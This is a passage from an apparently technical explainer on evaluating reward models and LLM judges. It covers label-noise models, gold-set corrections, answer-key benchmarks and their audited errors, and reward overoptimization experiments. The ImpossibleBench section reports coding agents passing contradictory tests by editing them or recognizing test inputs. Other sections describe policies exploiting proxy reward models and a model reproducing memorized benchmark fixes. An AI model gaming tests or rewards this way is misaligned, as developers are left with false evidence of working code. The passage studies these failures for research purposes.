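Neither study measured a reward model against its own annotators, where the dependence is more direct. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) tested a panel of 17 LLM judges on items from MMLU, an exam with an answer key, and found that the majority was wrong 23% of the time. If each judge were right 70% of the time and made independent mistakes, the majority would be wrong on 4% of items. So either the judges were individually little better than chance, or they made many of their mistakes on the same items.

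### What agreement can't reveal

#### Swapped labels

The estimated accuracies of 85%, 79% and 76% fit the data exactly as well as 15%, 21% and 24%, because subtracting every rater's accuracy from 100% leaves the agreement rates unchanged. Dawid–Skene needs an outside assumption to choose between the two sets, usually that most raters do better than chance. That assumption is reasonable for everyday requests but less safe for pairs that someone chose because the wrong answer is persuasive, where most raters might well do worse than chance.

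#### Pairs that differ in difficulty

The model treats each rater as equally accurate on every pair. Suppose instead that three raters are each right on 95% of easy pairs and 55% of hard ones, and that half the pairs are easy. Their true accuracy is 75%. For each rater, s is 0.9 on easy pairs and 0.1 on hard ones, so c for any two raters is the average of 0.81 and 0.01, or 0.41. The formula then gives each rater an accuracy of 82%, which is 7 points too high.

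The estimate is too high because easy pairs produce a lot of agreement, which the formula treats as spread evenly across all pairs. More elaborate models allow for differences in difficulty, but they need more labels per pair and assumptions about how difficulty varies.

#### Consensus that isn't the truth

Suppose one answer in each pair looks better to people, and it is better 90% of the time. In the other 10% of pairs, the better-looking answer is confident but wrong. Three raters each independently pick the better-looking answer 85% of the time. Their choices satisfy every assumption of the Dawid–Skene model if the "true label" is the answer that looks better. The method therefore estimates each rater's accuracy at 85%, but their real accuracy is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15, or 78%.

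As in the earlier example, where raw labels favor confident wrong answers, a reward model that always picked the better-looking answer would score higher than one that always picked the better answer. Adding more raters with the same weakness would make the estimates more precise but no more accurate.

Ba and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their model of LLM judges. They describe its hidden variable as the panel's consensus "rather than a correctness oracle", and use the term "correlation collapse" for a panel that looks confident because its members share a bias. They tried to find such cases by predicting each judge's verdict from the others' and by checking whether verdicts changed when they swapped the order of the answers or reworded the grading instructions. On votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), the panel's majority disagreed with the user on 34% of items. The disagreement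 rate was 19.5% in the half of the items that their method rated safest, and 22.2% in the half rated safest using the uncertainty from Dawid–Skene.

Each of these items has only one user's vote, so some of the 34% must be ordinary disagreement between people. On MMLU, which has an answer key, the majority was still wrong on 9% of the half that Dawid–Skene rated most certain, and on 6% of the half that the new method selected. Instability can reveal some shared mistakes, but judges may also hold a wrong opinion that does not change with rewording.

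#### Scores with more than two levels

A developer may only need to know which of several AI systems is best. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, prove that a developer can sometimes find this out without true labels. If a judge only passes or fails answers, does better than chance, and makes errors at the same rate for every system, a system with more good answers will always get a higher pass rate, even if the pass rates themselves are badly wrong.

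With three or more levels, the same assumptions are not enough. Suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to 3 with the following results:

| System | Scores of 1 | Scores of 2 | Scores of 3 | Average score | True average if the judge gives a 1 to a third of the answers that deserve a 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 20% | 40% | 2.00 | 2.10 |
| Y | 30% | 50% | 20% | 1.90 | 2.15 |

X is better if the judge is perfect, but Y is better if the judge is too harsh on middling answers. Both cases produce the same observed scores, so collecting more scores can't show which is better.

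The requirement that a judge make errors at the same rate for every system is also hard to meet. The Qwen judge in Goel and colleagues' study did not meet it, and its pass and fail verdicts alone ranked two systems in the wrong order. Kim and colleagues found a related bias. LLM judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too, and underrated more accurate models. The researchers recommend measuring each judge's errors on each model against true labels.

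### Correcting cheap labels with a small gold set

A few hundred careful labels can show how often and in which direction cheap labels are wrong, which thousands of cheap labels can't show on their own. The methods below take this gold set as given and use it to correct a much larger set of labels from ordinary annotators or LLM judges.

#### Prediction-powered inference

The simplest of these methods, prediction-powered inference, calculates a result from the cheap labels and then adds the average error that the gold set reveals. To estimate a reward model's accuracy, let f be 1 when the model matches the cheap label and 0 otherwise, and let y be the same for the gold label. With N pairs that have only cheap labels and n pairs that have both,

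$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - f_i)$$

In the earlier audit of 400 pairs, the reward model matched 69% of the original labels and 71.5% of the corrected ones. Suppose it matches 68% of the original labels on another 20,000 pairs. Adding the 2.5-point difference from the audit gives an estimated accuracy of 70.5%. The 95% interval is about ±3.8 points, compared with ±4.4 using the 400 corrected labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ gives the original labels less weight when they are less informative. It narrows the interval to about ±3.4 points, which would otherwise take about 670 corrected labels.

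This correction doesn't assume that mistakes are independent. Even if the reward model shares all the annotators' biases, the second term still measures their effect on its score. The method does need a gold set drawn at random from the same kind of pairs as the large set. If the developer dropped contested pairs from the gold set, the correction won't apply to the contested pairs in the large set.

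#### Limiting how bad the judge can be

Another approach models the judge's errors directly. Let θ be the share of outputs that are failures. A judge flags some real failures (its true positive rate, TPR) and some good outputs (its false positive rate, FPR), so the share it flags is

$$\text{flagged} = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\theta$$

We can solve for θ from the two error rates, but small mistakes in those rates can change the estimate a lot. Suppose 5% of outputs are failures, and the judge flags 80% of these and 10% of good outputs, or 13.5% of all outputs. A developer who thinks the false positive rate is 5% will estimate that 11.3% of outputs are failures, more than twice the real figure. Underestimating the true positive rate by 10 points would instead give an estimate of 5.8%. When failures are rare, most flags come from good outputs, so errors in the false positive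 rate matter much more than errors in the true positive rate.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates θ and both error rates together from a small human-labeled set and a large judge-labeled one. Its method, constrained maximum likelihood, keeps each error rate within a range that is 75% likely to contain it, given the human labels. These limits prevent implausible estimates when there are few human labels, but they introduce some bias if the true rate falls outside the range.

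The researchers tested the method on toxic comments and on unsafe answers from a language model. Its mean squared error, the average squared gap between the estimate and the correct value, was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods. Estimating error rates separately for pairs on which the judge was more or less confident reduced it by up to 23% on the toxic comments and just over 30% on the unsafe answers, with the largest gains when human labels were scarcest. Mean squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of gold labels, so a 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more labels, and a 30% reduction to having about 43% more.

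For a reward model, a failure would be a pair on which it picks the worse answer, and the judge would be whoever supplies the cheap labels. The equation works the same way, though Shen and colleagues didn't test it on reward models.

#### Bayesian calibration

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators*, wanted to know how often one AI system's answers beat another's. If a judge is right with probability q₀ when the first system's answer is better and q₁ when the second's is better, and the judge reports a win rate of k for the first system, the true win rate is

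$$p = \frac{k + q_1 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

With one prompt, Gemini 1.0 Pro had accuracies of about 0.78 and 0.53, which makes the denominator 0.31. A 1-point error in the observed win rate then becomes an error of more than 3 points in the result. Gao and colleagues therefore don't rely on single values. One of their methods draws 10,000 plausible values for k, q₀ and q₁ and calculates a win rate from each. Another is a Bayesian version of Dawid–Skene, which starts from a prior belief about the judges' accuracy and can run with or without human labels. The table shows the second method's average error in percentage points.

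| Dataset | Uncorrected win rate | Dawid–Skene, no human labels | Dawid–Skene, human labels from other systems' outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANNA (stories) | 7.9 | 13.2 | 8.1 |
| OpenMEVA-MANS (stories) | 6.5 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 16.7 | 12.3 | 11.0 |
| LLMBar (instructions) | 14.2 | 13.8 | not tested |
| LLMEval² (instructions) | 17.8 | 15.6 | not tested |
| MT-Bench (instructions) | 16.2 | 18.8 | not tested |

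Without human labels, the method made the estimate worse on two of the six datasets, and a developer could not have known which two. Human labels for other systems' outputs helped on all three datasets where Gao and colleagues tried them, though on HANNA the estimate was still no better than the uncorrected win rate. They found that human labels for about 30% of the pairs being compared were generally enough for a reliable improvement.

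The improvement is relative to the uncorrected win rate, which is a weak baseline. A developer with 300 randomly chosen human labels could ignore the judge and use the win rate in those labels, which would typically be off by only 2 or 3 points. A correction method is worth using only if it is more accurate than that. The experiments also used early judges, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Shen and colleagues' newer comparison is more demanding because its baselines already use the human labels.

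All these corrections can go out of date, because a judge's error rates depend on the outputs it sees. Gao and colleagues warn that their estimates can be badly biased when the judge's accuracy on the human-labeled outputs differs from its accuracy on the outputs being evaluated. Training a policy on a reward model changes the policy's outputs, often toward whatever the reward model overrates. A developer who measured the error rates on answers from the starting model will therefore need new gold labels for the trained one.

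## Can tasks with checkable answers stand in for intent?

Tasks with checkable answers can stand in for one part of intent, which is getting the answer right. A developer can label outputs with an answer key, a test or a proof checker, without asking anyone which output is better, and can run the same check on the policy's new answers as training proceeds. But most requests have no such check, and audits in 2026 found errors in a large share of the keys and tests that researchers had trusted.

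### Building preference pairs from an answer key

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built pairs this way for Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark for reward models. They started from five existing benchmarks with automatic checks. Three of these (general knowledge, math and graduate-level science) have answer keys. MBPP-Plus runs unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code gives the right output. IFEval uses programs to check instructions such as a minimum word count. The method has four steps:

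1. Sample 32 answers to the same prompt from one AI system.
2. Run the benchmark's check on each answer.
3. Drop prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers are correct, with exceptions for benchmarks that have few answer options. This removes very easy prompts and many lucky guesses.
4. Draw five pairs for each remaining prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect answer.

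Four AI systems produced 81,760 answers to 2,555 prompts, which gave about 12,800 pairs. The mistakes are the systems' own, not planted by a researcher.

The 32 answers also let researchers test best-of-n selection, because they can check whether each pick is correct. Picks should improve as n grows, but on MBPP-Plus many reward models' picks got worse, because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the reward model overrates.

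*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) aims for pairs of answers that are hard to tell apart, on the reasoning that an AI system that gets a question right on some tries and wrong on others will also struggle to tell those answers apart. The researchers sampled several answers from GPT-4o to difficult questions and kept only the questions with both right and wrong answers, which left 350 pairs. Some answers were marked wrong only because they broke a formatting rule, so the researchers dropped answers on which the automatic check and a second language model disagreed. LLM judges see each pair in both orders, and an inconsistent verdict counts as wrong, so a judge that guesses at random each time scores about 25% rather than 50%.

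*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the reward model four answers, one of which is correct, so guessing scores 25%. A reward model that rates the correct answer above any single wrong one 90% of the time would pick it from the four only 73% of the time, if the three comparisons were independent.

Some questions have several equally good answers, and RewardBench 2 scores these separately. Suppose two reward models score answers to "Name a color of the rainbow":

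| Answer | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Green | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Violet | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Brown (wrong) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Both reward models score every correct answer above the wrong one, which earns part of the credit. The rest depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Reward model 1 passes because its gap is 2 and its spread is 1, but reward model 2 fails because its gap is 1 and its spread is 4. A policy trained on reward model 2's scores would learn to answer "red" every time, even though the user didn't ask for red specifically.

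### What the check removes, and a shortcut it leaves

A check gives the same verdict every time, so these labels contain no annotator noise. If the key is right, the ceiling is 100%.

The check also gives no credit for persuasive style. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, includes a baseline that scores answers by length alone. On hard prompts, it matched 59.8% of people's votes, a higher share than five of the reward models in the comparison. On the correctness pairs, it averaged 46%, slightly worse than guessing. A reward model that had learned only that people like long answers would therefore do reasonably well on the votes but fail on the answer keys.

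The pairs can still contain shortcuts, though. On MBPP-Plus, the length baseline scored 31%, so a rule that always picked the shorter program would have scored about 69%. Only one of the other 15 reward models and LLM judges did better. High accuracy on those pairs is therefore weak evidence that a reward model can tell working code from broken code.

### Does ranking correct answers first mean capturing intent?

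Using checkable tasks to judge whether a reward model captures human intent depends on three premises: the tasks cover what people ask for, skill on them carries over to other requests, and people want the correct answer whenever there is one.

#### Coverage

There is no answer key for judging which of two condolence notes is kinder. Even in RewardBench 2, which aims for objective labels, programs checked the answers to only 160 of the 1,865 prompts. These 160 ask for things like an emoji at the end of every sentence. For 183 math prompts, the researchers used the most common answer among several AI systems as the key and verified every example by hand. For 475 factual prompts, they used labels that two language models agreed on. The other labels come from rubrics, manual checks, or instructions that deliberately made an AI system go off topic.

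Malik and colleagues also left some categories out of their safety questions, including subjective matters and underspecified requests, because developers still debate how AI systems should handle them. That is sensible for a benchmark of correctness, but it removes many of the requests where intent is hardest to judge.

#### Transfer to other requests

Skill on checkable tasks carries over to other checkable tasks. Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on RewardBench 2 and had each one choose the best of 16 answers on seven other benchmarks, most of which have automatic checks. The correlation between the models' RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of their choices was 0.87.

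Skill at judging checkable answers carries over much less to people's votes. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports two scores for each LLM judge on each of several benchmarks. For seven recent judges, the scores run from 66.9% to 93.5% on JudgeBench but only from 59.0% to 66.4% on Arena-Expert, a set of human votes. Kimi-K3 has both the highest JudgeBench score and the lowest Arena-Expert score. Using each judge's first score on each benchmark, the correlation between the two benchmarks is about 0.02. Noisy votes would narrow the range of scores, as they may have done on the everyday requests where reward models level off below 70%. They could also hide a modest correlation, so results from seven judges can't show that the two skills are unrelated.

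Frick and colleagues tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the policy trained with it. They trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on preference labels from a different reward model, and collected 12,190 votes on the results from visitors to Chatbot Arena. Calculated from their published scores, the correlation between a reward model's accuracy on the correctness pairs and its policy's rating is about 0.6, but with nine reward models the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.9. Accuracy on human votes was a better predictor, which they attribute to correctness and preference not always aligning. For example, InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter reward model beat the 7-billion-parameter version on correctness, 63% to 60%, but the policy trained with it was rated 31 points lower.

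Even when the goal is itself checkable, the top-scoring reward model may be a poor choice for training. Malik and colleagues trained one starting policy with 17 reward models and measured its average score on nine benchmarks, which was 54.1 before training:

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| From the policy's own model family, similar training prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
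| Built from a different version of Llama | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The reward models with the best benchmark scores barely improved the policy. The researchers attribute this to the mismatch in model families, which no test on fixed answers would reveal.

#### Correct answers that nobody wanted

Frick and colleagues explicitly assume the third premise, that expert humans would always prefer correct answers to incorrect ones. But a student who asks for a hint doesn't want the full solution, even a correct one. Someone who asks a quick question on a phone may find one sentence with a small rounding error more useful than three correct pages.

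Tan and colleagues partly address this problem by ranking the criteria. A response should first follow the instruction, then be correct, then have a style that people like. For example, when someone asks for the capital of Spain, they rank the true statement "1+1=2" below "Barcelona", which is wrong but tries to answer the question. That order is debatable, because a traveler who believes "Barcelona" is worse off than one who gets an obviously useless reply and asks again. The order is a judgment about what the person wants, so no answer key can supply it.

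For instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", Malik and colleagues could not say in advance whether a poor answer that obeys the rule is better than a good answer that breaks it. They therefore took all four answers from the same AI system, to keep quality similar, and removed rules that made the writing much worse. This makes the labels fair, but it also means the benchmark can't test how a reward model weighs the rule against the quality of the answer.

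### How often are the keys wrong?

Three audits in 2026 measured errors in well-known benchmarks. Their error rates aren't directly comparable because the audits selected tasks differently and counted different things as errors.

| Benchmark | What reviewers examined | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 138 of 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 often failed them | Tests or descriptions that make a task extremely difficult or impossible | 59.4% of the 138 |
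| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 731 public tasks, with close review of the 286 that a filter flagged | Overly strict or incomplete tests, and vague or misleading prompts | 27.4% or 34.1% of the 731 |
| FrontierMath (math) | All 350 problems | Errors that led to a correction or removal | 42% of the 350 |

#### SWE-bench Verified

Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real bug report in an open-source project. An AI system must change the code, and the change passes if it satisfies tests the system can't see. Three experts reviewed each task before the benchmark's release in 2024, which makes it a good example of a careful gold set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later review of the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and another team rechecked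 every problem they found.

As with the audits of suspicious labels, the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 flawed tasks, so at least 16.4% of the 500 are flawed. It was unlikely to find tests that accept bad code, since o3 would usually have passed those tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require details that a correct solution doesn't need. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that names the function differently fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check features that the description leaves out. For example, one task describes a single bug in a math function, but its tests cover three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

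If a developer turned these tasks into preference pairs, some answers labeled wrong would be correct programs, and the reward model could match those labels only by guessing or by using memorized details of the original fix. OpenAI found evidence of such memorization in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included the software version that had introduced a parameter the tests required but the description didn't.

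#### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decisions, confirming 200 as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken. Neither group closely reviewed the 445 tasks the filter had passed, so both figures could be too low.

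The two reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete fixes pass. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Such tests are dangerous in training because a policy can get full reward for unfinished work.

The best AI systems passed 80.3% of the public tasks. If 200 of those tasks were broken, only 72.6% were sound, so a system with that score must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. Some of those passes may reflect good work on flawed but solvable tasks. Others could come from lenient tests or from memory, and the score alone doesn't show which.

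*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of tasks to be unsolvable. A lower figure is unsurprising, because overly lenient tests don't make a task unsolvable.

#### FrontierMath

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath's problems, which typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them and that a human review would follow. When the corrected version came out in June, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* put the share of problems with errors at 42%. A breakdown on systems-analysis.ru lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. The errors weren't confined to the hardest problems, since the rate was 38% for the 50 hardest and 43% for the other 300.

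Errors in answer keys matter more as AI systems improve. If 5% of the keyed answers are wrong and a system fails all of those questions, they make up a tenth of the failures of a system that scores 50%, but half the failures of one that scores 90%. The same is true of a reward model near the top of a correctness benchmark, so its few remaining "mistakes" are worth checking before anyone trains the model to correct them.

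### Passing the tests and doing acceptable work

Even correct tests can cover only part of what a project needs. In *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, gave an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to merge as it stood, because of problems such as missing tests, poor formatting and low code quality.

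For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review code changes by AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. This figure is adjusted for their inconsistency, since they accepted only about two-thirds of the human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The agents might have produced acceptable code if they could have responded to comments, as a human contributor would, but code that passed the tests often wasn't what the maintainers wanted.

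Tests provide no preference label for a pair of answers that both pass. One code change may be three clear lines and the other tangled code that is hard to maintain. A developer who wants the reward model to prefer the first must ask maintainers to compare them. Maintainers sometimes disagree, so labels for the part of intent that tests miss are noisier than test results.

### Impossible tasks

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in existing coding tasks so that they contradict the written description. A solution that follows the description must fail, so an agent can pass only by violating it, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognizes the test inputs. The pass rate therefore measures how often the agent cheats. In one version based on SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed about three-quarters of the tasks.

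Passing tests that conflict with the task description doesn't by itself show that an agent cheated. Programmers sometimes treat tests as the real specification, and an agent that does the same may have misread the user's intent. A pass is much stronger evidence of cheating if the instructions say that the description takes priority, or tell the agent to stop and report a conflict.

The same method could produce preference pairs for a reward model, where one answer passes the tests by recognizing their inputs and the other explains that the tests contradict the description. Labels based on test results would favor the first answer, but the user almost certainly wants the second. A reward model trained only on such labels could score well on JudgeBench's coding pairs and still get all of these pairs wrong.

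### Formal proof

Formal proof is the strictest kind of check. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can verify, a small program checks every step of a proof. If it accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read. But a person or an AI system must first translate the problem into Lean, and the checker can't confirm that the translation means what its author intended.

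Small differences between a claim and its formal statement can change whether it is true. The claim that (a − b) + b = a is true in ordinary arithmetic, but if someone declares a and b to be natural numbers in Lean, subtraction stops at zero. Then 2 − 5 is 0, and (2 − 5) + 5 is 5 instead of 2. An AI system could correctly disprove the formal statement without addressing the claim its author had in mind. A formal statement can also be too easy to prove, because any conclusion follows if no number satisfies its conditions.

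A formal proof of Erdős problem 124 answered the wrong question. The mathematician Paul Erdős asked about writing large whole numbers as sums of powers of given bases. He stated the problem in three papers but left out a key condition in two of them. In late 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, produced a Lean proof of the version without the condition. Terence Tao pointed out that this version follows from an older result, Brown's criterion. The proof was valid and the formal statement matched the problem as written, but the written problem was weaker than the one Erdős originally posed.

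In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom test five AI systems on 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. A system succeeds if it proves or disproves the conjecture in Lean. They single out only GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded on two problems (3%). An error in translating a conjecture into Lean could produce a false success through either a proof or a disproof. Bloom chose the problems from 652 candidates for their interest and difficulty, so the benchmark also depends on a mathematician's judgment of which results are worth having.

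Mathematicians can catch many errors in translating a problem into Lean by asking someone who hasn't seen the original to translate the Lean statement back into English, testing the statement on cases with known answers, and rereading it whenever a famous problem turns out to have a surprisingly short proof. They could test a reward model similarly, by pairing a proof of the intended theorem with a proof of a slightly weaker one. Lean would accept both, so someone who knows which theorem was intended has to label the pair.

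## What do experiments with a simulated gold reward model show?

They show that optimizing a policy hard against a reward model first improves its answers and then makes them worse, according to a larger "gold" reward model that stands in for human judgment. Researchers use the gold model to label preference pairs, fit a smaller proxy reward model to the labels, and compare the two models' scores as the policy changes. The gold model can score an answer to any request, so the method also covers requests with no answer key, such as condolence notes.

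The rise and fall has appeared in several versions of the experiment. The exact numbers are less reliable because they measure how far one reward model departs from another, and the gold model also makes mistakes.

### The original setup

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a model because measuring small effects at many points would have taken too many human labels. Their experiment had six steps:

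1. Take the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on human labels for InstructGPT, and treat it as the gold model.
2. Have a policy with 1.2 billion parameters write pairs of answers to the same prompts.
3. Label 100,000 pairs, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the winner, and set aside 10% of them for testing.
4. Fit proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters to the remaining 90,000.
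5. Optimize against a proxy, either by best-of-n selection or by reinforcement learning.
6. Score the resulting answers with the gold model.

The researchers set the starting policy's average score at 0 and rescaled the gold scores so that one point equals one standard deviation.

The two models differ in size deliberately. Human judgment is probably too complex for a reward model to copy exactly, and a small model can't copy a much larger one exactly either. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the setup as simulating a large proxy's attempt to imitate people.

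### How far has the policy moved?

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against KL divergence, which measures how far a policy has moved from its starting point. For each answer the new policy writes, take the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. KL divergence is the average logarithm of these ratios:

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

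Suppose a policy that answered "yes" to a question half the time now always answers "yes". The probability of "yes" has doubled, so the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the policy instead now always gives an answer it previously gave 1% of the time, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

For best-of-n selection, we can calculate the divergence without running anything. Rank every answer the starting policy might write by its proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random answer is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale, but the best of n lands at rank u with n·uⁿ⁻¹ times the usual density. The average of log u for the winner is −1/n, so

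$$KL_{bon} = \log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 64, this is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats.

The formula doesn't depend on the quality of the proxy, so a reward model that ranked answers by an arbitrary rule would change the policy just as much, provided the scores never tied. KL divergence therefore measures how much the policy has changed, not how much it has improved or how strongly it has been optimized against the proxy. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n selection to reach the same gold score, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare methods. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score instead.

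### The rise and fall of the gold score

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The curves that fit the gold scores best were

$$R_{bon}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{RL}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β are positive numbers fitted separately for each method and proxy. Roughly speaking, α sets how steeply the gold score climbs, and β how strongly optimization eventually reverses the gain. The table uses invented values (α = 1, β = 0.25) to show the shape for best-of-n selection.

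| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

For best-of-n selection, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, with a height of α²/4β. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gold score returns to its starting level at twice the peak distance for best-of-n selection and at about 2.7 times for reinforcement learning. Meanwhile the proxy score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the proxy would think the model was still improving.

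Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted their later results up to n = 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning is less secure because they had already seen the later data when they chose its shape. It also probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, and the change was smooth enough to predict the peak for a proxy of a given size. More data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score, but making four passes over the same comparisons didn't. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL. A KL penalty during training acted like stopping early and didn't raise the gold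 score that a policy reached at a given KL. The researchers caution that this last result may depend on their training settings.

They also used the curve to estimate how much fresh labels would help. If α and β stay constant and the distances covered in each round add up, splitting the same total distance d into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, raises the final gold score by βd log k. They didn't test this prediction.

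### Why the gold score falls

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score by themselves. Suppose the proxy's score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. If the proxy scores an answer 2 points above the mean, the answer's expected gold score is 1 point above the mean. On average, optimizing harder against the proxy therefore raises the gold score half as much as the proxy score and never lowers it.

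Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far past the point where it stops improving answers.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this explanation in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They trained a model to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in the preference data, then checked whether the policy's answers contained tokens that were almost impossible under that model. Across three training runs, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 72–76% of comparisons when the policy's answer contained no such tokens and on 58–62% when it did. Answers containing them became more common as training continued. Penalizing these tokens kept the gold score rising even at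 KL distances where it had started to fall for policies trained with an ordinary KL penalty, so moving far from the starting policy isn't harmful in itself.

### Noisier labels and deliberate attacks

The original labels contained no noise, which is the least realistic part of the setup. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, flipped 25% of their labels to imitate human disagreement. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and their proxy models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion.

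They also trained five copies of each proxy that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the data. If the five score an answer at 2.0, 1.8, 2.1, 1.9 and −1.0, the plain average is 1.36, the lowest score is −1.0, and the average minus half the variance is 0.66. The last two rules for combining scores are more cautious because they penalize answers on which the copies disagree. With noisy labels, best-of-n selection using the plain average still overoptimized, while the two cautious rules avoided it up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. All three rules reached a higher final gold score than a single proxy, by up to about 75%. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty to avoid overoptimization. None of the rules can help when all five copies overrate the same answer.

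In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) drew each label using the Bradley–Terry probability from the gold scores, then flipped the labels of a random 30% of pairs. An answer with a 1-point lead would win about 73% of the time before the flipping and about 59% after it. They then trained a policy on the proxy with no KL penalty, to produce the most severe overoptimization, and the gold score still rose and then fell.

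In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) searched for the proxy's errors deliberately. They trained a policy to write answers that an 8-billion-parameter proxy scored highly and a second proxy scored very low, then graded the answers with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They counted an answer as a strict success if the proxy scored it above the average for ordinary answers and the gold model scored it about two standard deviations below. The attack succeeded on all 128 test prompts. Ordinary overoptimization found much milder errors. A policy that they had simply trained for too long succeeded on 1.3%, because its answers were often still good apart from quirks such as excessive formatting.

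### Which findings survive the objections?

The gold model is itself a reward model trained on human labels. If InstructGPT's labelers shared a preference for long answers, that preference is part of the gold standard, and a policy can raise its gold score by padding its answers. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, because the experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the labels but not the gap between the labels and what people intend. Their finding that a proxy goes wrong even after 90,000 noise-free labels still holds, since it doesn't require the gold model to be right. But the point where the gold score peaks is not a reliable guide to human satisfaction, which may have started falling earlier.

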